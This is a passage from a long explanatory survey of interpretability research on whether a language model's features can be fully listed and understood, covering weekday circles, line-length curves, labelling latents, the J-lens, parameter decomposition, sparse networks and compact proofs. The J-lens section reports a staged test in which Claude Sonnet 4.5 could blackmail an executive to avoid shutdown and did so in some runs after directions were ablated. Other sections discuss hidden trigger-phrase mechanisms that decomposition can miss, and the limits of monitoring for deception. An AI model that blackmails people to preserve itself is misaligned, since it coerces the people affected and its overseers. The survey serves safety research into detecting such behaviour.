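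Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, question whether the weekday circle is a circle. On a continuous ring, a point between Monday and Tuesday should mean something, such as late on Monday. Engels and colleagues had found some support for this, because "very late" moved a day's position towards the next day and "very early" towards the previous one.

Gupta and colleagues reproduced the movement in Llama 3.1 8B, but times of day shifted the position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it by similar amounts. They then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation halfway to the next day. This changed the predicted time by less than two minutes. An equally large move outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

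Uncertainty about the day didn't produce activations between the weekdays on the circle either. Given "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation mostly stayed in the direction of one of the two days and moved towards the circle's centre. On this evidence, the weekdays look more like seven ordinary features whose directions happen to form a circle, with the distance from the centre reflecting how definite the day is.

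In *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels (2025) presents the circles as a refutation of the idea that features are one-dimensional. That claim now seems too strong, at least for weekdays. But Gupta and colleagues studied only weekdays, which have seven separate values, and a concept that varies continuously, such as colour, might give a different result.

### Counting characters on a curve

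Emails and old documents often have lines of a fixed width. To predict where a line will break, a language model has to track the line's length in characters. But it receives text as numbered tokens that don't come with their lengths. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. If the next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters including the space and full stop, the model should start a new line.

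*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), an archival version of a study Anthropic published in October 2025, investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model's average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve that occupies about six dimensions. A simple test would have supported the more obvious guess that the model stores the count as a length along one direction, because a linear rule predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect.

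A straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 counts far enough apart, and giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use up 150 dimensions. The curve avoids both problems and makes the count easy to compare with the width of the line of text. The width has its own curve, and some attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that they match when the line of text is almost full.

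Removing the six-dimensional space damaged the model's predictions mainly where a line break came next. Substituting a different count changed whether the model broke the line. Inserting "@@", which marks positions in some computer files, diverted the attention heads that do the counting and disrupted the prediction.

Before they discovered the curve, Gurnee and colleagues tested for quantities they expected to find, and this went badly. They were looking for a single direction, and they didn't know that they had to distinguish the current count from the line's width or that the model stores the width only at line breaks. They made progress only after examining latents from a tool related to the SAE. Ten of these latents were each active over a different range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and the overlapping ranges suggested a continuous curve.

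### What the record supports

The record is fairly encouraging about researchers' ability to discover new formats. In the weekday and line-length cases, they started from latents that a dictionary had learned without labels and worked out how they fit together. Wrong assumptions also tended to leave visible signs, such as polysemantic neurons, the mixture of frequencies in multiplication, and groups of latents that seemed to do nearly the same thing. The formats were also related. A neuron's output is one direction in activation space, a direction is one dimension of a larger subspace, and the circles and curves all lie in subspaces of a few dimensions. Researchers could therefore extend their old methods.

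However, the new formats were much easier to recognise because people already understood the tasks. Everyone knows that hours, days and months repeat. Gurnee and colleagues were confused by what the latents represented until they generated text with lines of different widths and saw how each latent responded. They say that studying curves directly is straightforward for known continuous variables but difficult for complex concepts. Nobody can generate examples of deception graded from 1 to 150, as they could with line width.

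The line-length study also shows that a wrong assumption doesn't always show up in the results. The test for a single direction gave an excellent result, so a researcher who wanted only to know whether the model tracked the count could have stopped there. They would have been right that the model tracked the count but wrong about how it represented it.

The part of an activation that SAEs fail to reconstruct is the most obvious place to look for other kinds of feature. Engels suggests that it may contain dense features, which are active on a large share of inputs. SAEs are poorly suited to these because they are built on the assumption that only a few features are active at once. This is still a hypothesis, but researchers could test it by relaxing that assumption.

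Like the history of instruments, these examples don't show how often researchers miss formats, but they are reason enough not to treat the format an interpretability method assumes as settled. They give much less reason to expect networks to use unknown concepts, since the networks were tracking familiar ones, namely numbers, days and the length of a line.

### Computation without a stored feature

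In all these cases, the network had a feature to find. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher, doubts that this is always so. He criticizes the "strong feature hypothesis", his name for the claim that a network's whole computation consists of features that it stores as directions, each with a meaning people can understand in isolation. He accepts that there is considerable evidence for the weaker claim that networks store many features as directions, but he objects that researchers who find more and more examples of this can slip into acting as if the strong hypothesis were true.

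Smith draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A cell in a spreadsheet explicitly represents a number. A system tacitly represents information if it behaves as though it has that information, but no part of it stands for the information. A chess player might have an internal picture of the board, but something still has to use that picture to choose a move. If using a picture always required another picture, the explanation would never end, so at some point the system must do the right thing without another picture.

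One of Smith's examples is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. It may prefer one move to another because it searched many continuations and the preferred move led to better results. AlphaZero records the preference somewhere, but no single part of the program represents the reason. Similarly, a bacterium behaves in ways that help it reproduce, but it doesn't represent that goal.

This matters for safety. Suppose a model that sells insurance has learned three habits in training: it answers questions about fees briefly, gives long answers about benefits, and changes the subject when customers mention cancelling. Together these habits mislead customers. A complete list of the model's features might include fees, benefits and cancellation, but no feature for misleading customers, because the habits can mislead them without one.

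Smith's argument also applies to the London boroughs test, in which Templeton and colleagues took boroughs without a latent as a sign of missing features. Smith points out that this follows only if a model has an explicit feature for everything it knows. If some of the model's knowledge is tacit, a larger dictionary won't necessarily find the missing boroughs, and the test makes the list of features look more incomplete than it is.

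He adds that even explicit features may make no sense on their own. Many computer programs, for example, use a counter to record how many times they have repeated a step. The counter doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output, so someone would have to understand the program to know what it was for. Researchers who interpret a latent from the passages that activate it could easily miss a feature like this.

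Defenders of the search for features have some good replies. The chess example is weaker than it seems, because AlphaZero's search is ordinary, readable code that people wrote around the network. Smith himself would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. In the arithmetic and counting cases above, researchers also found quantities they could locate and change, where one might have expected a tangle of heuristics.

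Tacit knowledge isn't a feature on the usual definition, which is a property that the network represents and uses, so a list of features could omit it and still be complete. The omission would be a serious loss, though, because we could learn less from the list about what the network will do. Smith's argument is a stronger objection to enumerative safety than to the idea that someone could list every feature. He agrees that looking for features is useful for showing that a model contains something worrying.

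### Features that don't add up

Lucius Bushnaq, another interpretability researcher, raises a separate problem. SAEs are built on the assumption that the features' contributions add up to the activation. Bushnaq argues that this doesn't follow from every feature being a single direction, and that it may often be false.

The blue square in the earlier example has an activation of (1, 1). If some later neurons respond to blue things, some to squares, and some only to blue squares, then the network uses all three features. But "blue" and "square" together contribute (1, 1), and "blue square" contributes another (1, 1), so the total is (2, 2), twice the real activation. An SAE with a latent for each feature can reconstruct the activation only by giving at least one latent the wrong value.

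Bushnaq's example has a thousand animals and fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. Each animal's direction is a combination of the attributes. One part of the network looks up facts about elephants, and another warns people with allergies about furry animals. If researchers describe activations using the animals, the elephant lookup is easy to understand, but the allergy warning seems to depend on hundreds of animals. If they use the attributes, the warning is simple, but the elephant lookup has fifty inputs. Using both the animals and the attributes, each at half strength, reconstructs the activations correctly but makes both parts of the network look complicated.

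Critics of the example reply that the attributes are the real features and that "elephant" is just a name for a common combination of them. This would shorten the list but wouldn't make the lookup easier to understand. Bushnaq answers that a direction deserves its own entry if some part of the network treats it specially. He offers the example as a possibility and a guess about what is common, and he hasn't shown how often real models work this way.

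If Bushnaq is right, a list of all 1,050 features could still exist, but training an SAE to reconstruct activations would be the wrong way to find it. Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't show that the latents had the values the network uses. He suggests starting with the computation instead, by splitting the weights into simple parts and seeing which directions each part reads.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) offers some support for the usual approach. It assumes that every activation is a sum of a few features, and proves that if such a system exists and describes a sufficiently rich space, the system is "rigid", which would help with the worry that many different lists of features could be equally good. It doesn't answer Bushnaq, because he doubts the theorem's starting assumption.

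### One weekday feature or seven?

Sharkey and colleagues complain that nobody has a satisfactory definition of "feature", and the definition affects what a complete list would contain. Engels and colleagues propose counting a feature with several dimensions as a single unit if it can't be split into parts that vary independently or that never occur together. A continuous ring of weekdays would meet this standard better than seven separate states. Whether the list should have one entry for weekdays or seven therefore depends partly on the evidence that Gupta and colleagues dispute. It also depends on how close a fit is required, because real activations rarely fit the definition exactly and Engels and colleagues had to replace it with one that features can meet to varying degrees.

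The list could count line length as one curve or as the ten latents that cover it. Gurnee and colleagues see these as two descriptions of the same thing. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* argues that an SAE that reconstructs well must preserve the shape of a curved feature, even if it splits the feature across many latents. It also suggests that SAEs trained with different seeds may disagree because they cut the same curve in different places. On this view, researchers can't expect to agree on the number of features, but they could still check whether their list leaves anything out.

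That answer is reasonable if the purpose is to account for the network's activations, but it is less helpful to someone who has to recognise a dangerous feature from its pieces. Before Gurnee and colleagues worked out what the model was counting, they had dozens of latents that all seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and they could not clearly tell the latents apart by reading the passages that activated them.

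## Can a feature be found and still not be understood?

Gurnee and colleagues could work out what their line-break latents tracked because everyone already knows what line length is. If a latent tracked a concept no human has, researchers could record exactly when the latent was active and still give it a familiar name that doesn't fit, or no name.

Biologists have a similar problem with the roundworm *C. elegans*. They have mapped the connections between all its nerve cells, but John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that this map is not enough to meaningfully understand the worm.

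### How latents get their labels

A dictionary can have millions of latents, too many for people to interpret by hand, so researchers usually have a language model label them, as Heap and colleagues did. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the model compares texts that strongly activate a latent with texts that don't, and names what the first group has in common. To check the label, researchers have a language model mark which texts in a sample contain the concept, then measure how well the marks match the latent's activity.

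A label can do well on this check and still be wrong. Suppose a latent is active on 100 of 200 passages, and the language model labels it "complaints". The label fits 85 of the active passages and 10 of the inactive ones, so it is right about 175 of the 200, or 87.5%. If the 15 active passages that aren't complaints are all polite requests for a refund, and the 10 inactive complaints are all about the weather, then the latent is tracking something like "the writer wants a company to act". The best evidence of this is the pattern in the 25 mistakes, which the score doesn't show.

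In this example, an English phrase describes the pattern in the mistakes. If the latent represented an unknown concept, the mistakes would also have a pattern, but nobody would have a phrase for it, and the mistakes would probably look like noise.

Labels tend towards familiar concepts partly because they have to be written in existing words. Peng and colleagues treat a concept as something a natural-language description can pick out, and a language model's descriptions draw on the human writing it learned from. Researchers' hopes also push labels towards familiar concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim warn of a bias towards seeing human-like things in networks. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", reported by OpenAI in 2017, whose activity matched human judgements of sentiment reasonably well on a standard set of sentences. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name that marks it as the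 machine's version of sentiment, because it probably differs from ours in systematic ways that nobody has worked out. The new name would remind people to look for those differences, though it wouldn't reveal them.

### Image patterns that people can't see

Networks that classify images provide some of the older evidence for features that mean nothing to people. GoogLeNet, for example, correctly classified a photograph of a panda, but after researchers added noise too faint for people to see, it classified the photograph as a gibbon with even more confidence. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) discusses a 2019 explanation by Ilyas and colleagues, who attributed such failures to "non-robust" features. These features predict the right answer across many images, but a tiny change to an image can destroy them.

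A feature can be both reliable and fragile, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a photograph has 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. In pictures of pandas, half the pixels, scattered across the image, are on average 0.01 brighter than usual, and the other half are 0.01 darker. In pictures of gibbons, the pattern is reversed. Each pixel also varies by about 0.2 for unrelated reasons, so nobody could see the pattern. But a network can add up every pixel's difference from its usual brightness, counting the second half with the opposite sign. The total averages 100 for pandas and −100 for gibbons. If the unrelated variations are independent, they mostly cancel out and shift the total by only about 20, so the network is almost never wrong. Yet changing every pixel by 0.02 against the pattern lowers the average panda total from 100 to −100, even though the picture looks the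 same.

A feature like this belongs on a complete list, because the network represents and uses it. It is more doubtful that the feature is a concept. Boge thinks it is a stretch to attribute these failures to alien concepts. If a little make-up kept a police officer from recognising a wanted man, we would not conclude that the officer had an alien concept of the man. Boge thinks the network has only learned to associate certain pixel patterns with a label, and that a small edit breaks the association. He leaves open whether some non-robust features correspond to real patterns in the world that people haven't noticed.

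### The Actually Smart Hans problem

Boge is concerned that a network might succeed by using a feature that holds very widely and is scientifically important, but that no human has the concept to recognise. Scientists would then have excellent predictions without understanding why they worked, and could not build their own theories from them. He calls this the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", after Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof but was responding to subtle cues from his trainer. Machine learning researchers use the horse's name for the opposite case, in which a network succeeds by relying on something that won't hold outside its training and test data.

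His main illustration is SciNet, a network that Iten and colleagues built to find physical concepts in data. They trained it to predict a simulated pendulum's future position from its past positions, which it had to compress into three numbers before making its prediction. One of these numbers matched the damping, which determines how quickly the swings die down, and another matched the spring constant in the pendulum's equation, although they had not given it either quantity. The third number hardly varied.

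Boge points out that the researchers could interpret those numbers easily because they already knew which quantities to plot them against. Physicists with no concept of damping would not have known what the same numbers meant. Boge doubts that the concepts behind a theory as strange as quantum mechanics would be obvious from a network's internal values, given how hard it was for physicists to develop them.

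Researchers can sometimes tell that a network is using something they haven't identified. Boge describes an experiment in which Chang and colleagues trained a network to detect a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions. They then reweighted the data so that the network could no longer use the particle's reconstructed mass to detect it. In one version of the simulation, the network then did no better than chance. In another, where the particle interacted differently with electrons and positrons, the network still did somewhat better than chance. Its performance fell to chance only when the researchers also removed information about the different angles at which electrons and positrons scattered.

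Scientists could use the same method to look for unknown concepts by removing every quantity that experts can think of and measuring how well the network still performs. If it performs well, it might be using a concept that experts don't know, or a familiar quantity that they forgot to remove. Poor performance would be reassuring only about the task and data tested.

### Learning chess from AlphaZero

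In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and its 37th move in the second game surprised experts. According to Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, nobody yet understands the general idea behind the move, if there was one.

Researchers have made more progress with chess. Earlier studies had found activity inside chess programs that corresponded to familiar concepts such as king safety. Schut and colleagues (2023) instead searched AlphaZero for concepts that were new to human players but that people could learn. They developed procedures for finding and teaching these concepts, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world championship in classical, blitz or women's classical chess. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim report that the teaching succeeded with all four, and conclude that the concepts were "alien, but learnable".

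The AlphaZero result is better evidence for unknown concepts than the image patterns are. Chess has a clear standard of success, and if four world champions had something to learn from AlphaZero, ordinary experts very probably did too. The result also shows that people can sometimes learn a concept that was previously unknown.

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people could learn, so their study can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are teachable. Their students were also chess champions, who had the best chance of grasping AlphaZero's strategies, according to Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, who draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best what lies just beyond their present ability. It isn't clear who the equivalent experts would be for a language model that has learned from a large part of the internet. A player might also learn to find a certain kind of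 move without being able to explain what such moves have in common, and someone checking a model for dangerous features would need to be able to give that kind of explanation.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim make a new word for a machine concept by adding a token to a language model's vocabulary and training only the list of numbers that represents it. Each training prompt contains the new word and is paired with a preferred response and a rejected one. The word comes to mean whatever makes the preferred responses more likely. People can then use it in ordinary sentences. Because nothing else in the model changes, the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

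They tried this on Gemma, a Google model. The original model never complied with test instructions asking for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. It complied much more often when they replaced "ensure" with a new word trained for the purpose. Another new word stood for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. Random guessing would have a 69% chance after ten guesses. With the new word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses varied much more.

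In the first two experiments, people taught the model a concept of their own. The third tried to capture one of the model's concepts, what Gemma treats as "good". Gemma wrote several responses to each instruction and scored them, and the researchers trained a new word on the difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. When they asked for responses that were extremely good in this sense, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good", it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients.

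This gave people a way to refer to Gemma's standard, but they still had to read the responses to learn what it was. They then explained in ordinary English that Gemma rated effusive recipes highly and often gave refusals its lowest scores. The refusal itself is hard to interpret, since Gemma may simply have treated the prompt as a request for something dangerous. The researchers also chose the concept in advance by asking Gemma to judge quality, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can uncover a concept nobody thought to ask about.

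A researcher could try combining the method with an SAE by raising the value of an unlabelled latent, collecting the model's responses with and without the change, and training a new word on the difference. People might then learn what the word means by using it in many sentences, as children learn most of their words. This would work only for latents that noticeably affect what the model writes.

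### Discovering what nobody thought to look for

By 2025, researchers had reported some disappointing results for SAEs, including two large evaluations that Peng and colleagues discuss. In one, which used 113 tasks such as deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player, a classifier trained on an SAE's latents did no better than one trained directly on the model's activations. In the other, prompting a model to write about a chosen subject worked better than changing an SAE's latents. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority in response.

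Peng and colleagues reply that in these tests the researchers already knew which concept they wanted. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so SAEs are at a disadvantage when someone can train a detector for a concept directly. They think SAEs are much more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. For example, researchers have used them to study which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it, or which concepts a model uses to add two numbers. An SAE provides a long list of candidate concepts, and researchers can then test which ones matter.

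This is a reasonable explanation of the mixed results, but Peng and colleagues use "unknown" in a narrower sense, for a concept that the researcher couldn't have named in advance as the answer, even if it is familiar. Their example is "surprise", which a researcher might not have expected to predict clicks. Since their discoveries are natural-language descriptions, they don't include anything that nobody can describe.

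The more modest kind of discovery is still valuable for safety. A model that screens loan applications might be influenced by an ordinary property that nobody thought to check, and an SAE could reveal it. But a search for latents with good descriptions is likely to discard those that have no satisfactory label, which are the most likely to represent unknown concepts in the stronger sense.

### Reading activations as words

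Labelling can go wrong because it happens after the SAE has found a direction. Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic avoid this step in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) by starting with the words. For every token in a model's vocabulary, their method finds the direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later.

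They call the method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer, they measure how a small change in the activation would affect the model's final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They average the results over a thousand prompts to get a table of numbers, J, that converts any activation h in that layer into its typical effect on the final layer. The model already has another table, W, that turns final-layer activations into a score for each token. Leaving out a rescaling step, the J-lens scores every token by calculating

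W J h

and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Averaging over many prompts picks out what the model is generally disposed to say, instead of what it happens to say in one context.

The J-lens often lists tokens that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In an example from Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers ask the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears on the J-lens's list partway through the model's layers, and when the researchers replace the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answers 6 instead of 8.

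The directions influence such answers much more than their size would suggest. In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and name it. They split the model's representation of each item into a part made of a few J-lens directions, which typically accounted for only 6% or 7% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the small part for another item's put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with only 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same strength.

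In a staged test where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, the method's list included words such as "fake" and "fictional." The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers ablated the directions for these and similar words, it did so in 13.

However, the J-lens can name only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to realise that they belong together. The researchers describe ways to extend the method to phrases, but an unknown concept has no phrase either. It might appear only as a set of related words. When the model had read only "shark" at the start of a list, the J-lens gave "whale", "submarine" and "ocean", among others. Readers can see how those words are connected only because they already know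 about the sea.

The list also leaves out much of what the model is doing. About 25 J-lens directions are typically active at once, and together they account for no more than 10% of the variance in activations. In one test, the researchers gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. The model supplied an adjective, but "adjective" wasn't among the top ten words on the list at any point in the passage. It appeared only when they asked what part of speech the next word would be. The model evidently used the property both times, so someone monitoring the list would have missed it the first time.

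Most SAE latents lie largely outside the space that the J-lens covers. The researchers report that these latents mostly concern grammar and other low-level bookkeeping, which suggests that the J-lens covers much of what matters most. But that description depends on the latents' labels, and a latent for an unknown concept might easily be labeled as punctuation for lack of a better idea.

In some places, the J-lens also produces words the researchers can't interpret. They don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a single-token name, or "genuine content we are failing to recognize", and they haven't measured how common these words are. They consider the method useful for monitoring a model but insufficient by itself, partly because it might never reveal a harmful behaviour that had become automatic.

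### Do networks and people arrive at the same concepts?

Unknown concepts would be less of a concern if networks and people tended to form the same concepts. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, they do, because the structure of the world favours certain concepts, which very different learners will find. According to the related Platonic representation hypothesis, networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text.

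SciNet is a small example in favour, since it recovered, without being told about them, two quantities that physicists use. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) cites studies of larger scientific models, in which SAEs trained on protein models found latents for well-established biological concepts, such as the binding sites where other molecules attach. The chess programs that developed something like king safety are also good evidence if they learned by playing against themselves. Language models are weaker evidence, because they learn from text that people wrote using human concepts.

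These examples show that networks share many of our concepts, but they don't rule out that networks also have many concepts we lack. If the SAE that found binding sites also found an equally important property that biologists hadn't discovered, researchers might not label it, and nobody would list it as a success. Agreement among networks wouldn't rule this out either, since they could all learn a concept that people lack.

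Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that the gap between human and machine concepts will probably widen once machines surpass us, because by definition we don't yet know how to do what they can do. They are replying to a version of the convergence argument which holds that models have come to share more of our concepts as they have grown, so perhaps the remaining differences will disappear. They accept that the gap may have narrowed while machines were approaching human ability. AlphaZero fits their prediction, since it had concepts that world champions still had to learn.

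More recently, Posner and colleagues have objected that a network can predict something well without forming the concepts scientists use to explain it. They cite work by Vafa and colleagues, who trained networks on the orbits of planets. The networks predicted the planets' paths accurately, but tests of what they had learned found no sign of Newtonian mechanics. Similarly, a study of models trained on single-cell data found that their circuits reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control others.

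Posner and colleagues conclude that such models often fail to learn the real mechanisms. That may be right, but a test for Newton's laws can only show that a network doesn't use Newton's laws. The orbit networks might rely on shortcuts that work only for orbits like those in their training data, as Clever Hans relied on his trainer. They might also have learned a description of motion that works as widely as Newton's laws but that no physicist has thought of. Testing the networks on very different orbits would help to distinguish these possibilities, because only the shortcuts should fail there.

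## Can a system be vouched for without a full list of its features?

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a large language model, and many entries on the partial lists have no reliable description. Developers still have to decide whether to release their models, so researchers have looked for ways to support claims about a network without a complete list. They divide up the weights instead of the activations, train networks that are easier to check, prove limits on how badly a network can perform, or look directly for particular problems.

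### Parameter decomposition

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) leaves part of each activation unexplained. Parameter decomposition avoids this by splitting the weights into parts that must add up to the original weights. The rationale given in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) is that if training stores a network's mechanisms in its weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them.

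Lucius Bushnaq, who doubts that features simply add up to the activation, had recommended this approach. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) could apply it only to toy models and slightly larger ones. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They didn't decompose the table that converts tokens to activations and back, which holds more than half of those parameters.

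Each part measures how far an activation lies along one direction and adds a proportional amount along an output direction. Suppose a layer doubles two numbers, so that (3, 1) becomes (6, 2). We could split the layer into one part that doubles the first number and another that doubles the second. We could also split it into one part that adds the sum of the numbers to both outputs, and another that adds their difference to the first output and subtracts it from the second. For (3, 1), the sum is 4 and the difference is 2, so these parts contribute (4, 4) and (2, −2), which total (6, 2). Both splits are exact for every input, so we can't tell from exactness which parts the network uses as units.

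Researchers can also easily make the parts they find add up exactly to the original weights. They subtract those parts from the weights and count the difference as one more part. Bushnaq and colleagues do this for each table of weights they decompose, and call the difference the Δ-component. The sum is exact however much of the network the Δ-component contains. They train the other parts to keep it small, and they require the model to work without it.

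To find meaningful parts, they also try to make the model depend on only a few at a time. A second network estimates which parts matter at each position in a text. About 10,000 parts turned out to be in use, and on average 205 of them mattered at any one position. With every part in place except the Δ-components, the model predicted text as well as it had after 82% of its training. With only the parts that the second network had marked as mattering, it did as well as after 12%. The parts therefore cover the weights well, but the short explanation of any one prediction still leaves out a good deal. (The corresponding figure for GPT-4 was 10% after researchers replaced just one layer, although such different models are hard to compare.)

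Bushnaq and colleagues give an extreme example of a decomposition that is exact but explains nothing. It has a separate part for every text in the training data, chosen so that this part alone gives the model's output on that text, plus one more part that makes the sum exact. Each text requires only one part, but the decomposition is a lookup table that has nothing to do with how the model works.

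To rule this out, they require the output to stay the same whichever combination of the supposedly unimportant parts they remove. The lookup table fails this test because leaving in parts made for other texts would change the output. The rule also exposes parts that cancel out. If one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one shifts the score by 5, so the method has to count both as important.

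There are far too many combinations of "unimportant" parts to try them all, so training uses random combinations and ones that a search procedure picks to do as much damage as possible. The finished decomposition withstood a weak attack fairly well. A 20-step search moved the model's predictions by 0.83, on a scale where zero means no change. A 320-step search moved them by 40, a drastic change, so some combinations matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues think complete robustness would be too much to ask, because an adversary can exploit tiny accidental effects, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

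In their study of closing brackets, 14 parts were enough to predict the closing angle bracket in a short mathematical expression when the other parts were switched off. The same 14 failed completely when an adversary chose which of the others to leave on. An explanation built to withstand this kind of interference, for a very similar prediction, had 162 parts.

Rare mechanisms are a more basic problem. If a model responds in a special way to some secret phrase, the weights responsible are in the sum, because the sum is exact. But if the phrase never occurs in the text used for the decomposition, nothing in the training separates those weights from the rest. They could be in the Δ-component or spread across parts whose labels concern something else, so people may not be able to find the mechanism.

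The parts that researchers understand can still be useful. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the direction that one part writes to, and the model began to complete emoticons with a surprised face. They chose this example because it looked easy, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same behavior with fewer side effects. They also acknowledge that they traced how strongly the parts influence one another but not what the network computes from them, so even their detailed case studies are incomplete.

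### Networks with mostly zero weights

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small language models that OpenAI trained on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A zero weight is a missing connection, so each neuron had few connections and was less able to mix unrelated jobs.

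One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes (such as neurons) and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another neuron's value is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find where the quotation began, then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

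The researchers tested their circuits by replacing everything outside them with its average activation, and the models could still do the tasks. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance. Averaged over 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicted text equally well.

Understanding a circuit also let the researchers predict a mistake. One model determines how to close a nested list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. If this explanation is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model fail. The model did fail on such lists, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. This successful prediction is stronger evidence for the explanation than a good score on familiar inputs, because a wrong explanation would probably not have predicted the failure.

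However, each circuit is complete only for one task. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine. The other 32 may matter on other inputs. Some nodes had a single meaning across all the training text, but others didn't. Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. At nine connections a day, one person would need about 3,000 years to go through ten million connections, so checking a whole network this way would require automating most of the work.

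*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a procedure for testing whether a single weight has an explanation. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such networks have one, a far larger fraction than in ordinary networks. It also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable. This is fair, but it makes the overall percentage uninformative. If only one weight in a thousand is nonzero, 99.9% of the weights count as interpretable before a researcher has tested any.

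The main obstacle to using weight-sparse networks in practice is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary networks of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think these networks are unlikely ever to match the most advanced models. As a partial solution, the researchers trained sparse networks alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed a sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary network became much more likely to produce the other mark.

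They suggest building such a sparse copy for a narrow but important subject, such as deception. The copy might show in detail how a large model handles that subject, but someone would have to choose the relevant texts in advance. The copy could lack a form of deception that those texts didn't include.

### Compact proofs

A formal proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested, but the simplest kind of proof is to run the network on every possible input. Suppose a network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can check them all without anyone understanding the network. A language model has far too many possible inputs for this, even if it reads only short sentences.

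*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of how a network works to shorten a proof of its accuracy. The paper studies small networks that find the largest number in a list. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. Researchers turn the explanation into a program that takes the network's weights and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. With a good explanation, the program has less to compute and the guaranteed accuracy is closer to the real one.

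An invented example shows how the unexplained part of a network weakens the guarantee. Suppose the explanation is that the network attends to the largest number and copies it to the output, and the program can show from the weights that this always gives the right answer a lead of at least 5 points. If the program can also show that the rest of the network never reduces the lead by more than 3 points, the right answer always wins. If the rest might reduce it by as much as 6, the program has to count every input with a lead of 6 or less as a possible failure. If 80% of inputs have a bigger lead than that, the proof guarantees only 80% accuracy, even if the network is actually right 99.9% of the time.

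Compact proofs therefore don't require anyone to list or recognise a network's unknown features. Anything the explanation leaves out is still in the weights, so it weakens the guarantee even if nobody has thought of it. None of the other methods has this advantage.

Proofs are difficult because worst-case errors add up. Suppose a network has 100 unexplained components, each of which raises or lowers a score by 1. If they are unrelated, their effects mostly cancel, and the total is usually around 10. But a proof has to allow for a total of 100 unless someone can show that the effects cancel. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of errors as a key obstacle. They suggest that researchers might settle for estimates of what typically happens, which would give up the certainty of a proof. An unusual input, or one that an attacker designed, could make the errors add up instead of canceling.

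The networks in their study had one layer of attention and none of the MLPs that ordinary language models have in every layer. Even so, the researchers couldn't shorten the proof much for one of the main parts of the computation. A proof about a larger model would also need an exact statement of what to prove, and nobody has defined deceiving a user as exactly as "outputs the largest number."

### Auditing games

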